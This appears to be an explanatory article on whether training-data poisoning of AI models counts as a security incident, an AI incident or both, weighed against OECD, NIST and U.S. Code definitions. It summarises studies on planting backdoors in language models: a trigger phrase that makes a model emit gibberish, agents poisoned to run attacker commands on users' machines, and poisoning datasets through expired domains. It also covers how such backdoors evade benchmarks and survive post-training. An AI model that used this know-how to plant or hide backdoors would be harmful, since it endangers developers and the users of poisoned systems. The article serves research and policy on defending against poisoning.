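# Training-data poisoning: security incident, AI incident or both?

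## What is training-data poisoning, and why is it hard to classify?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the resulting AI model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the first known attack to 2006, when the target was software that learned to recognise computer worms. The problem has become more pressing because developers of large AI models now gather much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

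Security specialists record attacks on computer systems, while people who track AI failures record the harm that AI systems do. A poisoning case can fit one description or both, and for a while it may fit neither.

### How poisoned examples change a model

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of text, then train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples to make it useful and safe. This second step is called fine-tuning or, more broadly, post-training. Developers then deploy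 the model, and users start sending it inputs.

A model learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules that people write. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the data, and it does not distinguish patterns that occur naturally in the language from patterns that someone planted.

The crudest use of this spoils the whole model. In one early demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to throw out good messages. Developers can usually spot such damage because accuracy scores fall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a measure of it for language models, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

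Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ε is the share of training tokens the attacker has corrupted. If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 22, Δ is 0.1. In the paper's experiments with random corruption, larger models were more sensitive to the poison, and sensitivity also drifted during training.

A backdoor is a different kind of damage, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or a whole context. In 2017 researchers demonstrated an attack called BadNets, in which they added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a false label. The classifier learned to give that label to any picture with the patch, but worked normally on every other picture. Δ can therefore be close to zero even when the backdoor works perfectly, and a tester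 who does not know the trigger has little reason to suspect a backdoor.

Inspecting the data may not help much either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models a behaviour that appeared nowhere in the training data. They also used the technique to protect datasets. An owner can mark a dataset this way and later test whether somebody's model learned from it. So a planted behaviour does not by itself prove there was an attack.

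How the attacker reaches the data also matters. In outside poisoning, someone with no access to the developer's systems tampers with the data, for example through public web pages. In insider sabotage, the attacker is someone the developer has given access, such as a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples.

### The 250-document study

Until late 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, typically around 0.1%. This was reassuring because it meant that poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens, and poisoning a larger model would take even more.

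Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, producing 72 models in total.

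The backdoor was designed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this "denial-of-service" behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise in perplexity of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but 100 documents did not reliably produce the backdoor at any size.

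Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. The number of documents needed is only near-constant, though. In the charts Anthropic published with its summary, the smallest model responded latest and least to 250 documents, and the curves for the four model sizes overlap closely only at 500. One plausible explanation for why the number varies so little is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution from seeing more clean text.

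Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller sets of tests. In the first, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In the second, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate.

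The study has large gaps, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The study did not examine whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the post-training that every commercial model goes through. The pretraining backdoors were simple, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety guardrails. The researchers also put the poisoned data into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker must first find a way to get it there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) seems right that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

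### What the work of 2026 adds

Some of those gaps, including the one about access, have since narrowed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in web comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant text on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 documents in. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and considers that within reach of automated commenting. The attack is still feasible, but it is a much bigger and more visible operation than the figure of 250 suggests.

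The evidence has changed most on whether poisoning survives post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent, a model that carries out commands on a computer. The poison was designed to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine. When the trigger was ordinary text that might turn up on the target's own computer, the largest model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller two. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

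The poisoning did not show up on a set of standard benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if one of 32 attempts works, which is generous to the attacker, although they defend it on the ground that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times. Their main experiments also used about 100 million tokens of poison, some 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked at their lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Every model size was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows an effect of model size but leaves the near-constant document count largely untested.

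However, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues ran the same type of training, using the same public collection of safety preferences, and their backdoor's success rate barely fell, from 92.0% to 91.3%. One likely reason is that the first backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, which safety preferences train against, while the second made it run an odd command on a computer, which those preferences may not cover. If that is right, whether post-training removes a backdoor depends on the hidden behaviour, and each behaviour needs its own test.

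### The stages of a case

Nearly all the evidence on training-data poisoning so far comes from laboratories, where one team plants the poisoned data, trains the model and activates the trigger. Outside the laboratory, different parties carry out these steps. A complete case has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Someone adds, changes or removes data | The attacker, perhaps a website's operator |
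| Training | A developer trains a model on that data | The developer's data and training staff |
| Release | The developer offers the model, and other firms may build on it | The developer and its customers |
| Activation | The trigger appears and the model behaves as the attacker planned | The user, or the firm running the application |
| Harm | Someone suffers a loss or injury | The person affected |
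| Discovery | Someone connects the behaviour to the data | A researcher, the developer or an investigator |

Months can pass between one stage and the next. A poisoned page may sit on the web long before anybody collects it, and a model may be in use for a long time before the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI, different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building, so each may see only part of the sequence. The stages can also all happen within a day. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users as it talked to them, and the company withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

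Many cases stop part-way, for example because a developer filters out the poison before training or because the trigger never appears. Discovery can come at any stage. A researcher might find a backdoor before it has hurt anyone, while a victim might suffer harm without learning that poisoning caused it. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", a technique that can in principle trace an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples behind it. But the technique requires the training data, which the developer usually has and the victim does not.

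Experiments by Hu and colleagues show how loosely the stages can be connected. The target's own files could supply the trigger, so the attacker did not have to be present at activation. The attacker could also decide after release what the planted command would do. Someone examining such a case at the time of insertion could not have said what harm it would cause, or whether it would cause any.

### Two ideas of an incident, and four documents

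The standard American definition of a security incident is in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, part of the law on federal agencies' information security. An occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without legal authorisation, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. The second is that it is "a violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law, or of an organisation's policies and procedures on security and acceptable use.

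Each of the three protected properties has a legal meaning. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Confidentiality means keeping to authorised limits on who may see or disclose it, and availability means that people can access and use it in a timely and reliable way.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition beyond government. The guide, NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, is voluntary for private organisations and meant for most of them. It distinguishes between events, adverse events and incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. Deciding whether an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident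 often takes further analysis. In one of the guide's examples of an incident, an attacker compromises a vendor's software and the compromised version reaches customers. A poisoned model passed on to other firms looks much like this example.

An AI incident is generally understood as harm in which an AI system played a part. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit organisation, gives the examples of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a market crash, and a face recognition system that leads to the arrest of an innocent person. These harms can happen without an attacker, while a security incident requires only that information or a system be at risk. Poisoning is hard to classify because it begins with tampering with data and may harm a person much later and somewhere else.

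Four documents do most of the sorting.

- The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) is a definition, written so that governments can use compatible terms for actual and potential harm while each chooses what to address.
- NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy of attacks, meant to give people who secure AI systems a common language.
- MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a knowledge base of how attackers behave towards AI systems, and it holds researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks.
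- The AI Incident Database is an archive of reported harms, kept so that developers can avoid repeating them.

Attack taxonomies and archives of harms serve different purposes, so they can differ without contradicting each other. A taxonomy can give a name and number to an attack that nobody has carried out outside a laboratory, and an archive of harms can correctly leave that attack out.

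## Does the OECD definition make poisoning an AI incident?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident by the harm it leads to. Poisoning that has not yet hurt anyone is normally an AI hazard, the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. It becomes an incident when the poisoned model, or the work of building it, leads to a harm on the OECD's list. It is harder to decide whether damage to the developer is one of those harms.

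### The wording

The definition dates from May 2024 and appears word for word in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which describes an online collection of news reports that software sorts using the definition. An AI incident has four elements:

- There is an "event, circumstance or series of events".
- It involves the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems.
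- That development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm.
- The harm is (a) injury or harm to people's health; (b) disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure; (c) a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

Poisoning easily counts as an event. The injury may come months after someone plants the data, but a series of events can be a single incident.

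An indirect link is also enough. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, a 2023 survey of how other fields define incidents, says experts at OECD workshops warned that such links may be hard to prove. This is less of a problem for poisoning than it seems, because an event can be called an AI incident even if nobody finds the poison. If a hospital's model recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is harmed, that is an AI incident whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary bug.

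The harms in the OECD definition go beyond physical injury. In its notes to the definition, the OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation as breaches of rights, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. So a backdoor that makes an agent steal money, or a chatbot spread lies about someone, can cause an AI incident.

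The OECD defines an AI hazard in almost the same way as an AI incident, except that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses. A hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the finished model, and can arise at any stage of the system's life. The OECD does not say how likely a harm must be to count as plausible.

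The OECD also defines more severe categories. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious form of one of the other harms. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to either. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means and accepts that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. This could matter if many firms use a poisoned model and each loses a little.

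### Development, use or malfunction

The OECD definition covers harm that the development of an AI system leads to, with no condition about who acts or what they intend. A developer who trains on a poisoned web page is still developing the system, using bad data. This answers the best argument against calling outside poisoning "development", which is that the person who posts the page is not developing an AI system in any ordinary sense and the developer who collects it is a victim. Training is part of development, since the OECD notes that development can cause harm before a system is broadly deployed and gives the example of training on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. Insider sabotage is an easier case, since the saboteur works on the system directly.

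It is more doubtful that poisoning counts as a "malfunction". A backdoored model does something its developer never wanted, and most users would call that a fault. But the training software worked properly, and the model learned a pattern that was in its data. The OECD's later guidance is closer to this second view. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) give the example of a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data. They class this as developer error, a category for cases in which the AI itself may function as intended.

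"Use" covers many of the remaining cases. The OECD includes intentional misuse, so the term covers both an attacker who types the trigger and a customer who types it by accident. Poisoning has to fit only one of the three terms, and "development" has the best support in the text. Whether poisoning also counts as a "malfunction" therefore matters little. That term was not in the OECD's earlier working definition.

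A poisoned page that nobody has collected is at most a hazard. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and neither a web page nor a dataset does that. The page could still count as a hazard because a developer might plausibly train on it. That argument is weak for one page, since text planted in web comments has an estimated 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, but it is much stronger for a campaign across hundreds of thousands of pages.

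### Damage to the developer

Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a model that cost millions of dollars to train, and no customer has been harmed. Does the corruption of the model itself count as "harm to property"?

The argument for calling poisoning an AI incident is that developing a model on poisoned data produces a damaged asset. A model is valuable, a company may be unable to sell one with a backdoor in it, and the OECD accepts that organisations can suffer harm.

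Counting the corrupted model as a harm makes the AI system both the cause of the harm and the thing harmed. The definition covers what AI systems lead to, but poisoning is something an attacker does to an AI system. The OECD's stocktaking report also treats poor-quality training data as a potential hazard, because the data may produce an ineffective or biased system, which could then cause harm. On that account, a defective model is a source of harm but not yet a harm. This is the better reading, and it makes the corrupted model a hazard.

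Wasted computing power is a stronger reason to call poisoning an AI incident. A developer that scraps a poisoned model and trains it again loses money. The OECD explicitly counts financial harm, accepts harm that arises during development, and sets no minimum loss for an ordinary incident. Read literally, the text supports calling this an AI incident. The objection is that the same reading would include any expensive training run that fails because of a programming mistake, and governments would learn little about how AI affects people from a register full of those failures.

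The literal reading also has the odd result that a developer that leaves a backdoored model on sale has a hazard, while one that withdraws and retrains it has an incident because it suffers a loss. A government that adopts the definition could avoid this by excluding losses that fall only on the developer or by setting a minimum loss. The OECD allows either, since it lets jurisdictions choose which incidents and hazards they address.

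The OECD's monitor has applied the broad reading at least once. The OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) concerns an engineer in Beijing who deleted a company's models and training data to free server space for personal use. This was destruction rather than poisoning, because the engineer wasn't trying to change how a model behaved. The monitor labelled it an AI incident because it damaged property, on the grounds that the AI system's development and use "were directly harmed". That reverses the definition, in which development or use leads to the harm. The record is weak evidence of the OECD's position, because an AI model wrote the reasoning and the OECD warns readers not to report it as the organisation's official view. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for allegedly interfering with model training.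 The same logic would cover that case if the interference wasted computing time.

### Three points in a case

| Point in the case | Best label | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds poisoned data before training | AI hazard | A substantial financial loss from the clean-up |
| The developer releases a backdoored model, and nobody triggers it | AI hazard, or serious AI hazard if the backdoor could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone | The cost of withdrawing or retraining the model |
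| The trigger appears, and the model injures someone | AI incident, or serious AI incident if the injury is serious or fatal | Only the severity of the injury |

Poisoning that is discovered early is harder to label than the table suggests. The OECD's experts at first described a near miss as an event in which circumstances, not safety measures, prevented the harm. They later merged near misses into hazards because they found it hard to judge objectively how close an event had come to causing harm. The 2024 notes describe a near miss simply as an event that could have led to an AI incident. So poisoning might still be a hazard even if a developer's routine filter removes the poisoned documents.

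Developers of large models discard huge amounts of junk, and nobody could usefully record each hostile page as a hazard, so the word "plausibly" has to set the limit. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a simple backdoor and 100 did not. This suggests that a coordinated batch of several hundred documents would be a much better candidate for a hazard than a few stray ones.

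The plausibility of harm also matters after release, and it depends on the trigger as well as the hidden behaviour. A backdoor triggered by ordinary text on a user's computer can activate without further action by the attacker, while one that needs a rare phrase may stay inactive for years. Both are hazards if the behaviour is dangerous enough, but the first is more urgent.

Under the OECD definition, poisoning that leads to an injury is an AI incident, even if it was a deliberate attack. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harms, so it may count poisoning as an incident before anyone is injured.

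### What the OECD has written about attacks

The OECD's definitions do not mention attackers or security, but its stocktaking report does. The OECD observed there that AI systems may be "the targets of malicious intention leading to harm", and it counted examples such as "poisoned training data" and data breaches as AI incidents. It also explained that people may prefer the word "incident" to "accident" where an adversary could cause harm on purpose, as in cybersecurity.

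This is good evidence that the OECD's experts did not mean to leave poisoning to security bodies. Harm is still required, because the passage is about malicious intent that leads to harm. The report was also preparatory work, and the 2024 paper did not repeat the example.

The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and puts potential harm in a separate category, although its stocktaking report quotes broader definitions from security standards. Under ISO/IEC 27035, an international information security standard, an incident consists of events that "can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations". Tampering with a dataset on a developer's own servers could meet that definition before any training begins. Under ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for industrial control systems, violating a system's security policy is enough to count as an incident.

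### The common reporting framework

The definition does not specify what a report should contain, so Perset and colleagues drew up a form with 29 criteria, which they intend governments to use for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. They started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal on product recalls, and the OECD's monitor. None of the four is a cybersecurity reporting scheme, although the stocktaking report had listed alignment with such schemes as a goal.

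Seven criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

"Hazard" is one of the form's severity options, so a developer can use the form before anyone has been harmed. The date, country, name of the AI system and organisation behind it are optional.

No field records whether there was an attack, who carried it out, how they gained access, or whether a security authority knows about it. The mandatory question about the AI system's role comes closest. The person reporting can answer that the system directly caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. Further options are human error, breaches of the law, overreliance or intentional misuse, and "other". Intentional misuse includes malicious use, but Perset and colleagues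 describe it as someone misusing a system that may be working as intended, such as using a face recognition system built for security to watch people without their consent. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the system itself. Human error does not fit well either, since the attacker acted deliberately, although a developer who failed to check the data might also have made an error.

People filling in the form can choose several options, so a report of poisoning could combine "contributing factor" with "other" and a written explanation. Three optional fields would help:

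- Criterion 13 is a box for incidents linked to unintended or wrongful use.
- Criterion 21 is a box for incidents linked to the training data.
- Criterion 22 is a box for incidents linked to the model.

The form has room for short explanations, but a ticked training-data box could equally mean bias, copyright infringement or careless labelling, so the boxes alone can't be used to count poisoning cases. Countries can make more criteria mandatory. A country that wanted to track poisoning could require criterion 21 and add a question about deliberate tampering.

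### How the monitor sorts the news

The OECD's monitor does not yet take reports through this form. It relies on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD, the sorting has worked like this since November 2024:

1. The system retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts.
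2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from the company OpenAI, removes events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, using a summary of each event.
3. The same models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
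4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The system compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether to merge it with any of them.

The OECD narrows about 1,000 AI events a day to around 10 incidents or hazards, though elsewhere on the same page it gives an average of 30 a day.

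A majority vote removes some random errors, but it cannot correct a mistake the software makes on most of the articles. The OECD's *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation* (2025) is an example. Security researchers had warned that attackers could plant instructions in outside material that a coding assistant reads, which is a different technique from training-data poisoning. The software labelled four of the five articles as incidents, in one case on the ground that demonstrated exploits count "even if simulated". It labelled the fifth a hazard because nobody had reported any direct harm. The fifth label was correct under the OECD's definition, but the event was classified as an incident because of the majority vote.

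The monitor has classified other research differently. The OECD's *AI Models Can Subliminally Transmit Biases and Unsafe Behaviors During Training* (2026) classifies as a hazard the finding that unsafe behaviour can pass between models through model-generated training data, because no harm had occurred. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) classifies a trade in poisoned data as an incident because of broad harms such as misinformation, although it identifies no particular victim. Researchers who count poisoning incidents in the monitor should therefore read each record and not rely on the labels.

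It is hard to say how often the labels are wrong. The OECD's description of its current method gives no precision or recall figures. *Event Registry data* gives them for the classifier the OECD used before November 2024: 89% of the events it flagged as AI incidents really were (precision), and it found 90% of the incidents in the test set (recall). For naming the type of harm, both figures were only 57%. The older system also used a looser definition, which covered deviations from expected performance as well as actual and potential harm, so a backdoored model could have qualified without hurting anyone. The OECD is now relabelling the older records with the new method.

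A larger problem for poisoning is that the monitor depends on the press. If a developer finds poisoned data and quietly removes it, or nobody discovers a backdoor, there is no article to classify. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page acknowledges that many incidents never become public, which is why the OECD treats media reports only as a starting point. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses the monitor's data and sorts coverage into 14 themes, including cyberattacks. These trends measure what journalists write about, so a decline need not mean that there were fewer attacks.

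Even when a harm reaches the news, the monitor may record it without its cause. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and writes the summary when it first adds the event. If investigators trace an injury to poisoned data six months later, the new articles will probably become a separate record, and the original may still describe an unexplained failure.

Reports from developers could fill part of this gap, but in early December 2026 the OECD still described open submissions to the monitor as under development. It also planned to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. The definitions on the same page still dated from May 2024.

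## What does NIST's taxonomy of attacks settle, and what does it leave open?

The taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, covers only attacks, for which the OECD's reporting form has no field. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), gives each kind of poisoning a name and an index number so that investigators can describe a technique in the same way. It does not define a security incident, so investigators need the legal definition for that, which fits insider sabotage well but outside poisoning less well.

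### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five characteristics:

- the type of system, which is either predictive AI (software that classifies or forecasts) or generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content)
- the stage at which the attack happens, mainly training or deployment
- the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt other people's access to the system (availability), make it misperform in a way the attacker wants (integrity), extract private information (privacy) or, with generative AI, get round restrictions on misuse
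- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data, source code or the model's parameters
- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from full ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box")

The 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues is easy to place on most of these. It targets a generative system during training, and the attacker controls some training data and apparently needs little knowledge of the model. The goal is harder to classify. A model that produces gibberish is useless to its users, which suggests an attack on availability. But the gibberish appears only after a trigger, which makes the attack a backdoor. For generative AI, the index lists backdoors only under integrity and privacy, so two careful people could give this attack different index numbers.

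| Class | Index number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Someone mislabels much of a photo collection, and the classifier trained on it is wrong about almost everything |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | A bank's fraud detector learns to approve one customer's payments and otherwise works normally |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | A face recognition system admits anyone who wears a particular pair of sunglasses |
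| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 (availability) and NISTAML.026 (integrity) | Thousands of phones train a shared model by sending updates to a server, and hijacked phones send harmful ones |
| Supply-chain attack | NISTAML.05, with NISTAML.051 for a poisoned model | Someone publishes a free model with a backdoor, and a company builds a product on it |

Model poisoning changes a model's parameters directly, so it is not training-data poisoning, although the result can look the same. NIST also separately numbers "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies examples but cannot choose their labels. This happens with malware detectors, for instance, when attackers submit files to a shared database and antivirus tools label them.

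Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning of generative models in their chapter on supply-chain attacks, but their numbered index lists only model poisoning under that heading. Since June 2025, the report's publication page has also noted an error on the page that contains most of the index, and NIST has left the correction for a future revision. Anyone who records cases by number should therefore note the edition.

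In early 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the input to the finished model. But Hu and colleagues later triggered backdoors with ordinary text from a target's own files, so a backdoor attack doesn't always require control over the input.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. It also uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, where Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition uses "AI". According to its abstract, the draft still arranges attacks by method, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition is the latest final version until NIST completes the draft.

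### What a label for a method leaves out

Outside its list of references, the 2025 edition contains the word "incident" only three times, all in a short passage on real poisoning attacks. Vassilev and colleagues first use it for a case in which someone submitted many slightly altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that the service would misclassify the family. The other two uses also cover Microsoft's chatbot Tay and several campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails.

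Vassilev and colleagues never define the word. They seem to mean an attack carried out in the real world, whether or not it fully worked, since they describe the Gmail campaigns as attempts. This is ordinary usage, and it doesn't provide a test for new cases.

An index number cannot replace such a test. NISTAML.023 applies equally to a laboratory demonstration, a batch of poisoned pages that a developer's filter removed, and a backdoor that was used to empty someone's bank account. The number doesn't record when an attack happened, who was harmed, or whether it succeeded, and somebody has to measure success on the trained model. Souly and colleagues' attacks with 100 and 250 documents would get the same number, though only the larger one worked reliably.

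Whether anyone must report a case depends on the law that applies to the organisation, and often on how serious the effects were. NIST's document is voluntary guidance and expressly creates no legal requirement.

The taxonomy also leaves out part of many attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data, and leave attacks on the underlying computers to older security taxonomies. If an intruder steals a password, enters a company's data store and changes the labels on its training images, NIST's index has a number for the changed labels but none for the stolen password, which is the part a security team would most quickly recognise as an incident.

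### Poisoning under the legal definition

The definition in the U.S. Code can be met in either of two ways. The first is actual or imminent jeopardy "without lawful authority" (the jeopardy test). The second is a breach of the law or of security policy, or an imminent threat of one (the policy test).

The jeopardy test requires danger rather than damage, so a backdoor can qualify before anyone triggers it. A dataset is in actual jeopardy once someone has corrupted it, and so is a model that has learned from it. A poisoned web page that no developer has collected is rarely even an imminent danger, because most pages never reach a training set. "Imminently" differs from the OECD's "plausibly" because it concerns how soon something may happen, not only whether it could. A campaign that might reach some developer's training data in three years could be an AI hazard today without being a security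 incident.

Integrity means different things in the law and in the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues count an attack as an integrity violation if it makes the system misperform in the way the attacker wants. One of their examples is a pair of printed spectacle frames that fools a face recognition system. The frames leave all stored information unchanged, so they do not damage integrity in the legal sense. An attack listed under "integrity violations" in NIST's index therefore does not necessarily meet the legal test.

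Poisoning usually involves a modification, but it matters whose information changes. Someone who alters labels in a developer's stored dataset has plainly modified it improperly. Posting a new web page, however, changes nothing the developer holds until the developer's own software copies the page and its own training run changes the model's parameters. It is reasonable to call those changes improper because the attacker steered them, but a developer's lawyer could argue that the developer chose every step.

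The "information system" element is the easiest to apply. The definition also covers information, and a dataset and a model's parameters are both stored information, so nobody has to decide whether a model is itself a system. The element can also apply to a victim other than the developer. If an attacker hacks a news site to plant poisoned text, the site has had a security incident even if no developer ever collects the text.

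The words "without lawful authority" are harder to apply, particularly when the attacker has broken into nothing.

### Poisoning without a break-in

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could corrupt widely used datasets by buying expired web domains. Publishers of huge image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the pictures from the listed sites. When a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and those who use it later see different data.

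"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of the domains behind ten datasets. By buying expired domains, an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 of 400 million) or in the larger COYO-700M. The paper's text says $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images across the ten datasets, while its table, which includes three newer datasets, gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in one large dataset from 2022.

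These shares are large enough for an attack to work. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Another version made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Because an attacker could not change the captions, the researchers had to find pictures on purchasable domains whose captions already suited the attack.

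The researchers did not poison any public dataset. They bought six domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every request for a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have corrupted. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

Suppose somebody does use it, and a developer trains a model on the swapped pictures. The definition concerns authority to jeopardise the information. The buyer owns the domain and may publish pictures there, but that gives them no right to corrupt another company's dataset. On this reading, the poisoning can be unauthorised even if the purchase was lawful. The jeopardy test would fail if the authority to publish were what counted, but that reading fits the wording less well.

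This reading could go too far, because publishers can normally change their own pages without permission from the people who copy them. Vassilev and colleagues mention free tools that artists can use to alter their own pictures and protect their copyright, but that can also poison a model. Artists have full authority over those pictures, and a developer that took them without asking has weak grounds for complaining of a security incident.

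Split-view poisoning is a stronger case for a security incident than the artist's because the developer receives a different picture from the one the list described. A cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does, would have revealed the swap. A developer that finds deliberately swapped pictures in its training data should therefore treat them as a security incident. The status of a newly posted page is much less certain because it replaces nothing. Regulators could remove the doubt by stating that deliberate poisoning counts as a security incident even when nobody breaks in.

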